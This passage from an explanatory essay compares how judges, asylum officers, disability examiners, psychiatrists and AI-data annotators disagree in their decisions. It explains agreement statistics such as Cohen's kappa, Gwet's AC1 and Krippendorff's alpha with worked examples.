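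These findings support Evans's point about managers, perhaps more strongly than his own case does, because annotators have fewer ways to resist than social workers. They also suggest that a firm's annotators may agree because they have learned what their reviewers accept, much as each baseball league's umpires learned its strike zone. Compared with officials, annotators in closely managed firms may therefore differ less from their immediate colleagues and more from people in other firms, though neither study measured this. Annotators who work alone with little checking probably have more room to follow their own reading of the rubric.

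Image annotation has a close parallel to Boston's special classes. If the client's list has no category for what an image shows, annotators may have to use one that doesn't fit. They will then appear to agree about what the image shows, even though their labels match only because the list gave them no suitable category.

Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein apply Lipsky's theory to the algorithm instead of the annotator. In *Street-Level Algorithms* (2019), they argue that systems which decide individual cases, such as whether a YouTube video can earn advertising money, now do work like that of street-level bureaucrats. An official faced with an unforeseen case can reconsider what the rule is for before deciding. An algorithm applies what it learned from earlier cases and, at best, adjusts after it has made the decision. Alkhatib and Bernstein also discuss automated quality control in crowdwork,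 where a worker who responds sensibly to an unusual item may lose pay because the system treats the answer as a mistake. (Their contrast fits the classifiers of 2019 better than newer language models, which can work through a written rule before they answer.)

Annotators are more like judges setting precedents than clerks at a desk, because their decisions can affect people beyond the cases they handle. A harsh clerk affects the people who come to her window, but a group of annotators who take "helpful" to mean "brief" can influence the answers a chatbot gives to all its users.

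## How large are the differences when the cases are comparable?

If one welfare clerk approves more claims than another, she may be reading the rules more generously, or her claimants may be worse off. Researchers have two main ways of telling these apart. They can give many people the same written files and compare the decisions, although each person is then judging a written account rather than the real case. Or they can study an institution that assigns its real cases more or less at random, so that each decider gets a similar mix over time. No two deciders rule on the same person in such a study, so researchers can compare only their averages.

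### The same files for everyone

In the early 1970s, American federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and higher courts rarely reviewed their choice. For *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (1974), Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge of the Federal Judicial Center sent the same reports on convicted offenders to 50 judges and asked what sentences they would impose. In one case the answers ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999) add that the disagreement did not come from a few eccentric judges, and they cite a later reanalysis which found that much of it came from different assumptions about parole. Two judges who both wanted an offender to spend three years in prison could name different sentences if they expected different release dates.

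In *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues dealt with that problem by asking judges how long an offender should actually serve. In late 1979, interviewers showed 264 federal judges sixteen short descriptions of people convicted of bank robbery or fraud. Each description gave seven facts, including the offender's age, criminal record and role in the crime. The published analysis covers 208 of the judges.

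The average prison term was seven years. Clancy and colleagues divided the variance in prison terms by source. The features of the cases accounted for 45%, which is the part the judges agreed on. Level differences accounted for 21%, with some judges giving longer terms across all sixteen cases. The other 34% came from interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Most of these were pattern differences (22.8% of the total variance), in which judges gave different weight to the same fact. Judges disagreed most about how much worse bank robbery was than fraud (11.7%), and next about how much a criminal record should count (4.8%).

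Level and pattern differences were therefore about equally large. The remaining 11% is harder to interpret. Some of it reflects agreement among the judges, who on average treated a guilty plea as a reason for leniency towards accomplices but not ringleaders. Some may be occasion differences, which the survey could not isolate because each judge sentenced each offender only once.

Both kinds of difference were large when measured in years. The published sums of squares imply that the judges' average sentences had a standard deviation of about 2.7 years. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the same survey to estimate that two randomly chosen judges would give the same offender sentences 3.8 years apart.

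The percentages depend on which cases the judges saw. Clancy and colleagues deliberately used extremes, such as no previous arrests versus twelve arrests and four convictions, or less than $1,000 versus more than $100,000. If the offenders had been more similar, the cases would have explained a smaller share of the variance. The share also depended on the type of punishment, and case features explained only 4% of the variance in fines and 1% in time under supervision.

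*Noise* reports a similar exercise at an insurance company, where underwriters independently set premiums for the same customers. Kahneman and his co-authors took pairs of underwriters and divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. The median result was 55%, which is the difference between a premium of $9,500 and one of $16,700. The company's executives had expected about 10%. The company's claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, differed by a median of 43%. These figures come from one unnamed firm, so they are weak evidence about insurers in general, but they show that managers can be badly wrong about how consistent their staff are, probably because two underwriters rarely price the same customer.

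The main objection to such studies is that a file leaves out much of what someone deciding a real case would know. Anderson and colleagues doubt that a simulated case can provide the same information as a real one, or that judges will take as much care when nobody is going to prison. Clancy and colleagues accept that judges might have agreed more if they had known more, but cite research suggesting that people who decide sentences and parole use only about five factors. They also found that four features of the cases had nearly the same order of importance in their study as in an analysis of real sentences. This suggests that the judges took the exercise seriously, but it doesn't confirm how much they would disagree in court. Missing facts may exaggerate disagreement if judges fill the gaps with different guesses. A live hearing might also increase disagreement, because judges can react differently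 to a defendant's manner.

### Real cases assigned at random

Many courts assign cases by lot. Anderson and colleagues describe clerks who pulled envelopes from a spinning hopper or drew judges' names from a deck of cards, sometimes shuffled in the dark or sealed with wax to prevent tampering. Over hundreds of cases, each judge should get roughly the same share of violent offenders and first-time offenders. If one judge's sentences are still longer on average, the difference probably comes from the judge rather than the cases.

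In the best-known study of this kind, *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag examined decisions at four levels of the American asylum system, from the first interview with an asylum officer to the federal courts of appeals. These included about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. The researchers compared judges in the same court on applicants of the same nationality, because people from one country often have similar grounds for fear. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, and another in the same building granted it to 88%. The researchers concluded that the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk assigns the application to a particular official.

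*Refugee Roulette* reports that an applicant's chances also depended strongly on the judge's gender and previous career, and on whether the applicant had a lawyer. Unlike judges, lawyers aren't assigned to cases at random. They may improve a case, but they may also choose stronger ones.

Later figures suggest that the variation persisted. The blog Immigration Courtside reproduces a news report in which the grant rates of San Francisco's immigration judges ranged from 3% to 91%. Schrag told the reporter that the level of variation had not changed in a decade, while the president of the immigration judges' association discounted the statistics. She had some reason to, because the San Francisco range, unlike the Miami comparison, does not separate applicants by nationality. If some judges hear mostly applicants from countries with weaker claims, part of the range reflects differences between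 their cases. Both comparisons also use the most and least generous judges in a court, and two typical judges will differ less.

The asylum study did not surprise specialists in administrative law, because scholars had already found similar disparities in other agencies. *Refugee Roulette in an Administrative Law Context*, Taylor's response to the study, calls the findings "déjà vu" in its subtitle. Disability benefits are a useful comparison because the examiners have much more detailed instructions than the sentencing judges of 1979 had.

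To qualify for Social Security Disability Insurance, an American worker must be unable to do substantial paid work because of a medical condition. Examiners follow the same five steps in every case: they check whether the applicant is working, whether the condition is severe, whether it is serious enough to qualify by itself, whether the applicant could do a past job, and whether the applicant could do any other job. For the last step, they have a grid that takes account of age, education and work experience.

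In *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?*, Maestas, Mullen and Strand (2013) used the variation among examiners to study how benefits affect employment. Their data covered about 2.2 million applications decided by some 8,700 examiners in 2005 and 2006. Interviews with managers at twelve offices indicated that computers assigned nearly all applications by rotation, although specialists sometimes handled terminal illnesses and some offices gave trainees particular kinds of condition. After allowing for the type of condition, they found no sign that assignment depended on applicants' age, past earnings or anything else they could observe.

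On average, examiners approved 36% of applications at the first decision, with rates ranging from 17% at the 1st percentile to 64% at the 99th. This range exaggerates the disagreement because it includes differences between offices that serve different populations. After comparing examiners within the same office and adjusting for the mix of cases, Maestas and colleagues found a standard deviation of 6 percentage points in approval rates. Given similar applications, an examiner one standard deviation above average would therefore approve about 42%, compared with 36% for an average colleague.

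Small caseloads can also exaggerate the spread. Suppose every examiner applies the same standard and approves 36% of applications in the long run. In a batch of 30, luck alone would often produce rates from about 19% to 53%. In a batch of 250, the study's average caseload, the range would shrink to between 30% and 42%. Maestas and colleagues excluded examiners with fewer than 30 cases and also tried a correction that pulls extreme rates towards the average, most strongly for examiners with few cases. The correction narrowed the full range from 2–100% to 14–75%, so luck explained some of the most extreme rates but not all of the variation.

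Maestas and colleagues estimate that 60% of first decisions depend on which examiner handles the case. Appeals greatly reduce the first examiner's effect on final results, because about three quarters of the rejected applicants who appeal eventually succeed. The final result still depends on the first examiner for an estimated 23% of applicants.

An examiner whose approval rate is 10 points higher raises an applicant's chance of eventually receiving benefits by 2.3 points. The 23% figure extends this to the whole range, from an examiner who approves nobody to one who approves everybody. But almost no examiner is near either extreme, and without the strictest and most generous 1%, the estimate falls to just under 11%. If every applicant went to an average examiner in the same office instead, only about 2% would get a different final result. All three estimates come from the same data, and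 they can't be used to judge which examiners were right. The 23% is the share of applicants for whom some examiner would have changed the outcome, while the 2% is closer to what an agency would change by making every examiner average.

### When equal averages hide disagreement

A comparison of averages can also miss disagreement entirely. Raters 1 and 3 in the boiler example had the same mean but never gave the same score. Similarly, if half of all applicants had back pain and half had depression, one examiner could approve only those with back pain and another only those with depression, and both would approve 50%.

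To estimate how many applicants an examiner's strictness affects, Maestas and colleagues assume that a lenient examiner would approve everyone a strict one approves, plus some others. They tested part of this assumption by calculating each examiner's approval rate from all the types of condition except the applicant's own. This rate predicted whether the applicant would receive benefits for every type except a miscellaneous category containing about 4% of cases. Examiners who are lenient with back problems therefore tend to be lenient with depression too.

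This is good evidence for level differences, but it can't rule out pattern differences. An examiner may be lenient overall and still reject some people whom a strict colleague would accept. Maestas and colleagues acknowledge that testing this properly would require an audit in which different examiners decide the same cases. In the 1979 survey of judges, which could detect both kinds, pattern differences were as large as level differences. Studies based on random assignment may therefore understate how often two officials would disagree about the same person.

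### Do tighter rules narrow the gap?

Sentencing rules in the American federal courts became tighter in 1987 and looser in 2005, and researchers compared judges before and after each change. Under the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, a commission wrote guidelines for crimes committed from November 1987 onward. They are mainly a grid of 258 boxes. A judge scores the seriousness of the offence on one axis and the offender's criminal history on the other, and the box where they meet gives a range of sentences, with the maximum only 25% above the minimum. A judge could depart from the range if the offender had helped to prosecute others or the case was unusual.

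Anderson and colleagues measured the gap between judges before and after the change. They took the difference between two judges' average sentences and divided it by the overall average. For example, if one judge averages 37 months and another averages 33, and the overall average is 35, the gap is 4 months, or about 11%. For offices with more than two judges, the measure uses the expected difference between two picked at random.

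Anderson and colleagues first had to find courts that really assigned cases at random. They interviewed court clerks and tested whether judges in the same office had similar shares of drug, fraud and violent cases. Twenty-three offices that were otherwise suitable failed the test, leaving 26 offices and 77,201 cases from 1981 to 1993. Only three of the 13 districts in three previous studies met their conditions.

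The researchers also had to account for chance. Comparing judges' average sentences directly for 1986–87 gave a gap of about 31%, but the same method gave a gap of about 24% when the researchers randomly assigned the actual sentences to imaginary judges, who could not differ in severity. They therefore used a statistical model that treats an unusually high or low average as partly the result of chance. The model estimated the gap at 17%, or 4.9 months, in the two years before the guidelines, and 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. The gap narrowed less in months than in percentages because sentences generally became longer.

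Before the guidelines, a judge's severity was fairly stable, correlating at 0.70 to 0.75 from one two-year period to the next. The gap also narrowed when Anderson and colleagues followed the same judges over time and when they held the mix of offences constant, so neither new judges nor changes in the types of crime explain the result.

Other changes in the law might explain the narrowing. Congress introduced severe mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially. About half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 did not fall under the guidelines. The study also measures the sentences judges announced, which did not always match the time people served. Before the guidelines, parole officials used their own grid to set release dates, so they may already have evened out some of the differences. The reform abolished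 parole for newly sentenced offenders. Differences in time served may therefore have narrowed less than differences in announced sentences, which fell from 17% to 11%.

Even the earlier gap of 17% is much smaller than the disagreement in the 1979 survey, where judges' sentences for one offender differed by an estimated 3.8 years, more than half of the average term. This is mostly because the studies were designed differently. Anderson and colleagues averaged over caseloads, which cancels pattern differences, while the survey compared judges on a single file, which includes them. The survey also compared judges from all over the country, and Southern judges were substantially harsher, while Anderson and colleagues compared judges only with others in the same office. The survey's files contained little information, which may also have added some disagreement.

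In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and it made them advisory. In 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough* gave judges more freedom by limiting review on appeal and allowing them to depart from the guidelines over policy disagreements. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) was the first national study of what followed, using data on almost 400,000 defendants. An earlier version, a 2013 working paper, matched more than 600,000 defendants sentenced between 2000 and 2009 to their judges. In that version, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average gave sentences 2.6 months longer than an average judge's before *Booker* and 5.3 months longer after the 2007 decisions.

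| Period | Guidelines | Difference in sentence | Who is compared | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 | None | 4.9 months | Two typical judges in an office | Anderson and colleagues |
| 1988–93 | Binding, after a transition | 3.9 months | Two typical judges in an office | Anderson and colleagues |
| 2000 to *Booker* | Binding | 2.6 months | An average judge and one a standard deviation harsher | Yang |
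| After *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, to 2009 | Advisory | 5.3 months | An average judge and one a standard deviation harsher | Yang |

The two studies use different measures, but Yang's can be roughly converted. If judges' averages follow a bell curve, two judges picked at random will differ on average by about 1.13 standard deviations, so Yang's figures become about 3 and 6 months. The studies also cover different courts and use different methods, so the table can't show whether judges were further apart in 2009 than in 1986. The changes within each study are more reliable. The gap narrowed when the rules became binding and widened when they became advisory. Mandatory minimums could explain much of the first change, but it is harder to think of something other than the rules that would explain both.

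Yang describes a smaller study by Ryan Scott that suggests advisory rules let judges' sentences diverge. Scott examined ten judges in the Boston courthouse, who all had the same sentencing grid and the same new freedom to depart from it. Some gave sentences below the guideline range in about 16% of cases, as they had before *Booker*, while others now did so in as many as 53%. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average difference between lenient and harsh judges grew to more than two years.

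*Examining Current Federal Sentencing Practices*, by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, covers more than 370,000 cases completed between 2007 and 2011. Yang reports that TRAC found statistically significant, unexplained differences between judges in over half of the courthouses studied. In a separate report, TRAC cautions that a difference between judges is not necessarily unwarranted, because justice requires some discretion to consider the whole of a case.

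Another approach is to compare each sentence with what the guidelines recommend. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) calculates how far each judge's sentences are, on average, above or below the bottom of the recommended range, then compares judges in the same city. This allows for some judges having more serious cases, but it assumes that two cases are alike if the guidelines treat them alike. Anderson and colleagues made this objection to the Commission's 1991 evaluation, which sorted cases by the factors in the guidelines and found less disparity after the guidelines took effect. They pointed out that this only confirmed that judges were following the guidelines more closely.

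All of these studies compare judges, so they miss differences that arise earlier, when prosecutors choose the charge, as Kuh did with New York's drug dealers. Yang identifies prosecutors' use of mandatory minimums as a prominent source of disparity in its own right. If the law requires two judges to impose the same ten-year minimum, they will appear to agree, even though a different prosecutor might have chosen a charge that led to half the sentence.

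## How is agreement between raters measured, and what can the figure hide?

Researchers can compare judges' sentences in months, but labels such as "harmful" or "schizophrenia" have no unit. For such labels, they usually ask two or more raters to label the same items and calculate how well the labels match. The result measures inter-rater reliability, the degree to which raters give the same items the same or consistent labels.

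### From percentage agreement to kappa

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Suppose raters A and B read 100 chatbot answers to tenants and decide whether each answer includes a step the tenant could take today and whether it contains dangerous advice. They agree on 90 answers on each question. On practical steps, both say yes to 45 answers and no to another 45. On dangerous advice, both say yes to only 2 answers and no to 88. For each question, A alone says yes to five of the remaining ten answers, and B alone says yes to the other five.

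Two raters would sometimes agree even if they never read the answers. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that allows for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two raters who label at random but say yes as often as the real raters did. On practical steps, each rater said yes to half the answers, so random raters would both say yes to about 25% and both say no to about 25%, agreeing on 50%. On dangerous advice, each rater said yes to 7%, so random raters would both say yes to about 0.5% (0.07 × 0.07) and both say no to about 86.5% (0.93 × 0.93), agreeing on 87%.

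Kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The top of the fraction is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the bottom is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80 for practical steps and (0.90 − 0.87) / 0.13 = 0.23 for dangerous advice. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and raters who agree less often than chance get a negative value. *ragR* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating AI answers, points out edge cases in the formula. If one rater says no to everything while the other uses both labels, kappa is 0 however often they agree. If both say no to everything, kappa is undefined.

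### The dispute over rare labels

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti drew attention to cases like the second one, in which raters agree on nearly everything but kappa is low. Researchers often call this the kappa paradox. Whether it is a fault in kappa depends on what the labels are for. Although 0.23 may seem unfair to A and B, who agreed on 90 answers out of 100, they agreed on only two of the 12 answers that at least one of them flagged as dangerous. That should worry an organisation that wants to find dangerous advice.

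Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement on yes and agreement on no separately. Agreement on yes is twice the number of joint yeses, divided by the total number of yeses from both raters. For dangerous advice that is 4/14, or 29%, while agreement on no is 176/186, or 95%. For practical steps both are 90%. These two figures show whether the raters agree less on yes or on no, which kappa alone doesn't. They also show how little evidence there is about the rare label. If the raters had agreed on one more dangerous answer and one fewer safe one, kappa would have been 0.32 instead of 0.23.

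Other statisticians preferred to change the formula. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare several alternatives in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014). One, PABAK, fixes expected agreement at 50% for any yes-or-no question. The most popular is AC1, which Kilem Gwet introduced in 2001. Gwet assumes that raters are certain about some items and guess at random between yes and no on the rest, so only the guesses can produce agreement by chance. Nobody can observe the number of guesses, so he estimates it from the labels, treating an even split between yes and no as a sign of more guessing. If p is the average share of yeses, expected agreement becomes 2p(1 − p), which is 13% for dangerous advice instead of kappa's 87%.

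| | Percentage agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical steps | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dangerous advice | 90% | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Two raters who say yes to 7% of answers at random | 87% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The last row illustrates the main argument against the alternatives. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, show that AC1 can be close to 1 even when the raters' labels are unrelated. They point out that 2p(1 − p) is how often two independent raters would disagree if each said yes at rate p, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. In their most extreme example, two raters each say yes to 90% of items and disagree on 20% of items, the most those rates allow. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11.

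Gwet's assumption seems reasonable if the raters examined every item and most were easy. But raters who click "no" out of habit produce the same lopsided labels, and AC1 is then calculated as if they had been certain. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised, but the random raters in the last row would score about 0.86 on that too. However, Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, cite simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. They regard the coefficients as answers to different questions, and advise researchers to choose one before seeing the results and to report raw agreement and the frequency of each label with it.

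Menzner and Leidner also show how a long list of labels can inflate raw agreement. Three annotators could mark each sentence of a news article with any of 31 types of bias. For one sentence, the first annotator chose two types, and the others chose neither. Agreement for that sentence was still 89%, because all three had left most of the 31 boxes empty. Adding more irrelevant types would raise the figure further. Empty boxes are informative if the rater considered each one, as when an aircraft engineer goes through a checklist of possible defects and finds none.

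Recent AI datasets still use AC1 for the reason its supporters give. *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test for AI models that analyse video, had a second annotator repeat its quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". Agreement was 91% and AC1 was 0.879. Neither figure shows how often the annotators agreed on the unacceptable items, which quality control is supposed to find.

### When one rater is stricter

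Feinstein and Cicchetti described a second paradox, which matters more for telling level differences from other kinds of difference. Suppose A and B now judge whether 100 answers are polite. Both say yes to 40 and no to 40, and they disagree about the other 20. If each rater says yes to 10 of those 20, each has said yes to half of all the answers. The agreement expected by chance is then 50%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60.

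Now suppose that A says yes to all 20 disputed answers, so that A has called 60 answers polite and B only 40. Expected agreement falls to 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%, and kappa rises to (0.80 − 0.48) / 0.52 = 0.62. B is stricter than A in every disagreement, yet kappa is slightly higher than when neither was stricter, because raters who say yes at different rates would agree less often by chance. The effect is larger in two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, in both of which the raters agree on 60% of items. Kappa is 0.13 when one rater says yes to 60% of items and the other to 70%, and 0.26 when the rates are 60% and 30%.

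An organisation that saw only 0.60 or 0.62 could not tell which situation it was in, and the two may need different remedies. If all 20 disagreements go one way, getting B to be less strict might resolve most of them, but if they split evenly, the same change would settle some and probably start others. The simplest check is to report how often each rater says yes. The bias index gives similar information. It subtracts the number of answers to which only B said yes from the number to which only A did, then divides by the total number of answers. It is 0 for the even split and 0.20 for the one-sided one. Statistical models can also estimate each rater's severity directly.

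### Scales, larger teams and missing labels

Cohen's kappa is for two raters and unordered categories, and it counts every mismatch equally. That makes little sense for essay scores, where a 4 and a 5 are closer together than a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale, linear weights make a one-point gap count a quarter as much as the maximum gap of four points. Quadratic weights make it count a sixteenth as much, so the result depends mostly on large disagreements.

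Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. For each item, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree, so if two of three raters say yes and the third says no, one pair in three agrees. It averages these shares over the items and works out chance agreement from all the raters' labels combined. Every item must have the same number of labels.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it works for any number of raters, including when each has labelled only some of the items. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, so alpha also suits ordered scales and numbers. Even for two raters with categories and no missing labels, alpha can differ from Cohen's kappa, because alpha combines the raters' labels when calculating chance and kappa keeps them separate. In the politeness example with the stricter rater, kappa is 0.62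 and alpha is 0.60. James (2026) is therefore not quite right to call the two equivalent for such data in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures for language research.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the raters or random error. One important choice among its versions is whether to measure consistency, which requires only that raters' scores rise and fall together, or absolute agreement, which requires the scores to be the same.

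The three raters in the boiler example show how much this can matter. Rater 1 gave the answers 4, 3 and 5, and rater 2 gave them 3, 2 and 4. Percentage agreement is zero. The intraclass correlation for consistency is 1.00, because the raters differ by exactly one point each time. For absolute agreement it is 0.67, because the variance between answers is 1 and the variance between the raters' levels is 0.5, and 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67. Rater 3 gave 3, 5 and 4, which matches rater 2 on two answers out of three. Percentage agreement therefore makes raters 2 and 3 look the most alike, even though they gave the letter 2 and 5. (Three answers are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few for a real estimate.)

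Consistency is enough if each rater's scores are used only to decide which of two answers that rater prefers. Raters need absolute agreement if an answer has to reach 4 to pass, or if different raters score different answers, because a rater's severity then affects the result. An ordinary correlation, such as Pearson's, measures only whether scores move together, so it can't show that one rater is harsher.

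A reliability figure can describe one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores. If single scores have a reliability of 0.50, the average of four raters has a reliability of 0.80, provided their errors are independent. Researchers who publish averages may reasonably report the second figure, but it doesn't mean that any one rater's scores are that reliable.

Low reliability on a scale can also mean that the items hardly differed. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators scored the evidence and explanations attached to German fact-checks on six qualities. The average alpha was only 0.157, while AC2, the version of AC1 for scales, averaged 0.764. The researchers attribute the gap to a narrow range of scores and note that 73% of the annotators' paired scores were within one point of each other.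 This is good evidence that the annotators did not disagree by much, but the low alpha still means that their scores were a poor basis for ranking the items.

### What counts as good agreement?

Researchers often translate a coefficient into words, usually with a scale from a 1977 paper by Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their divisions were arbitrary, though they thought them useful. Other researchers divide the scale differently. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, describe several standards that psychiatric researchers have used.

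| Coefficient | Landis and Koch | Spitzer and Fleiss (1970s) | DSM-5 field trials | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | Fair | Not satisfactory | Questionable | Poor |
| 0.48 | Moderate | Not satisfactory | Good | Poor |
| 0.78 | Substantial | Satisfactory | Very good | Tentative |

In AI work, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.6 as generally acceptable and 0.8 as strong. None of these thresholds changes with how common each label is, so of the two sets of labels with 90% agreement, the one for practical steps would count as substantial agreement and the one for dangerous advice as fair.

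The choice of coefficient can also change how the same ratings are described. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, one pair of clinicians had a kappa of 0.565 for schizoid personality disorder, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which is "substantial". Vach and Gerke object to using this scale for AC1 because Landis and Koch designed it for kappa, and AC1 is usually higher. *AnyGroundBench* applies the scale to its AC1 values and calls the agreement "substantial to near-perfect".

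A band can also make a rough estimate look exact. *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Decision Tool Anxiety Disorders* reports on a checklist for finding patients who need specialised care. Raters agreed 98% of the time about acute suicidal or self-destructive behaviour, and alpha was 0.79. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.45 to 1.00, which spans the bands from moderate to almost perfect. For an item about subtypes of obsessive-compulsive disorder, agreement was only 84%, but alpha was 0.82 and the interval was much narrower, from 0.74 to 0.89.

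It seems better to compare a coefficient with what trained people achieve on a similar task, if somebody has measured it. James describes a related proposal to replace universal thresholds with benchmarks based on repeating the annotation.

### Benchmarks from psychiatric diagnosis

Psychiatrists use detailed written criteria and have measured their agreement for decades. The best-known recent figures come from tests of the fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-5), the American Psychiatric Association's handbook. In *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013), researchers at 11 academic centres had two clinicians interview the same patient on separate occasions. The clinicians, who didn't know the patient's earlier diagnoses, interviewed in their usual way and then completed a computerised checklist of the criteria.

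The researchers obtained precise enough estimates of kappa for 23 diagnoses. Kappa was between 0.60 and 0.79 for five of them, between 0.40 and 0.59 for nine, between 0.20 and 0.39 for six, and below 0.20 for three. It was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.46 for schizophrenia, but only 0.28 for major depression, one of the most familiar diagnoses in psychiatry.

David Kupfer, who led the revision of the manual, described the reliability of most diagnoses as "good to very good" in a *Psychiatric News* report (2012). This is true by the trials' own standard, but only one of the 15 adult diagnoses would have been satisfactory by the standard Robert Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss used in the 1970s, which required more than 0.7. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, objected to lowering expectations. Kupfer and his colleagues had argued that psychiatry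 should be judged by what is usual in medicine, and the letter replied that researchers who found a reliability of 0.39 to 0.43 for skin lesions in children had called it poor.

The designers of the DSM-5 trials had reasons to expect lower agreement than in trials of earlier editions. They included patients with several disorders or unclear symptoms, whom earlier trials had often excluded. Boberg and colleagues note that kappa for schizophrenia fell from 0.81 in the third edition's trials to 0.46 in the fifth's. However, for a third of the patients in the third edition's trials, two clinicians rated the same interview. When clinicians hold separate interviews, the patient may mention different things or feel different on the day, so some of the disagreement in the DSM-5 trials may not come from the criteria.

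Combining results could also hide large differences between centres. For mild neurocognitive disorder, kappa was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at the University of California, Los Angeles. The combined figure of 0.48 counted as good, although it was far from the figure at either centre. Bipolar I disorder had a kappa of 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. The centres had different patients as well as different clinicians, so the trials can't show whether some clinicians applied the criteria better.

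Boberg and colleagues used written cases to remove differences between interviews. In 2025, 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry in 19 countries read one or two of nine cases and chose a diagnosis from a list of 30 disorders, which the researchers then combined into broader groups. Chance agreement was about 13%, so the alpha of 0.48 corresponds to two doctors choosing the same group about 55% of the time (0.13 + 0.48 × 0.87). Alpha was 0.50 for psychiatrists and 0.45 for trainees, a difference that could easily have been chance. Experience made no significant difference either.

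The doctors all had the same text, so most of this disagreement must have come from how they interpreted it. The figure still depends on the study's design. Three of the nine cases were schizophrenia, which the researchers included partly because it is hard to diagnose, but choosing from a short list probably made agreement easier. The figure also can't be compared directly with the DSM-5 kappas, which each measure agreement on whether a patient has one particular disorder. Still, these results make it hard to argue that a kappa around 0.5 means the raters were careless.

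### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Reliability is whether raters give matching labels, and validity is whether the labels measure what they are supposed to. Two raters might both wrongly believe that tenants are always allowed to withhold rent until a broken boiler is fixed. They would then agree that an answer recommending this is correct. They could label 100 answers about rent with a kappa of 1 and be wrong about every answer that depends on this belief.

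Suppose two raters each label 80% of yes-or-no items correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 68% of items, because both will be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every item but still be only 80% accurate. Adding more raters who make the same mistakes, or averaging their scores, won't improve accuracy.

Boberg and colleagues measured accuracy as well as agreement. Overall, 66% of the diagnoses matched the reference diagnosis, but the match rate was 94% for the bipolar case and between 37% and 54% for the three schizophrenia cases. Doctors often mistook schizophrenia for obsessive-compulsive disorder, a personality disorder or bipolar disorder, so two of them could easily agree on the same wrong diagnosis. This test of accuracy also relies on agreement, since the reference diagnosis for seven of the cases was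 a consensus that senior psychiatrists had reviewed. The researchers describe the reference diagnoses as informed points of comparison rather than a definitive truth.

The DSM-5 researchers use fever to explain how a sign can be reliable without being enough for a valid diagnosis. Doctors can agree on whether a patient has a fever, but patients with fevers don't all have the same disease. Psychiatrists validate a diagnosis with outside evidence, such as whether patients with it respond to the same treatment or have a similar course of illness. Similarly, a housing lawyer could check a sample of answers about tenancy law.

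Some ways of raising agreement can make labels less valid. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and may increase agreement for the wrong reasons. An oversimplified rubric can have the same effect. The 200-word limit, for example, would make raters mark down an answer for including a carbon monoxide warning.

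## How can a rater's severity be separated from the quality of what is rated?

In the boiler example, rater 2 scored every answer one point lower than rater 1, which was easy to see because both scored the same three answers. If rater 2 had scored three different answers, the low scores could have meant either that rater 2 was strict or that the answers were poor. Kappa and the other agreement coefficients can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't estimate each rater's severity. Researchers in educational testing and medicine use other statistical models that do.

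### Many-facet Rasch measurement

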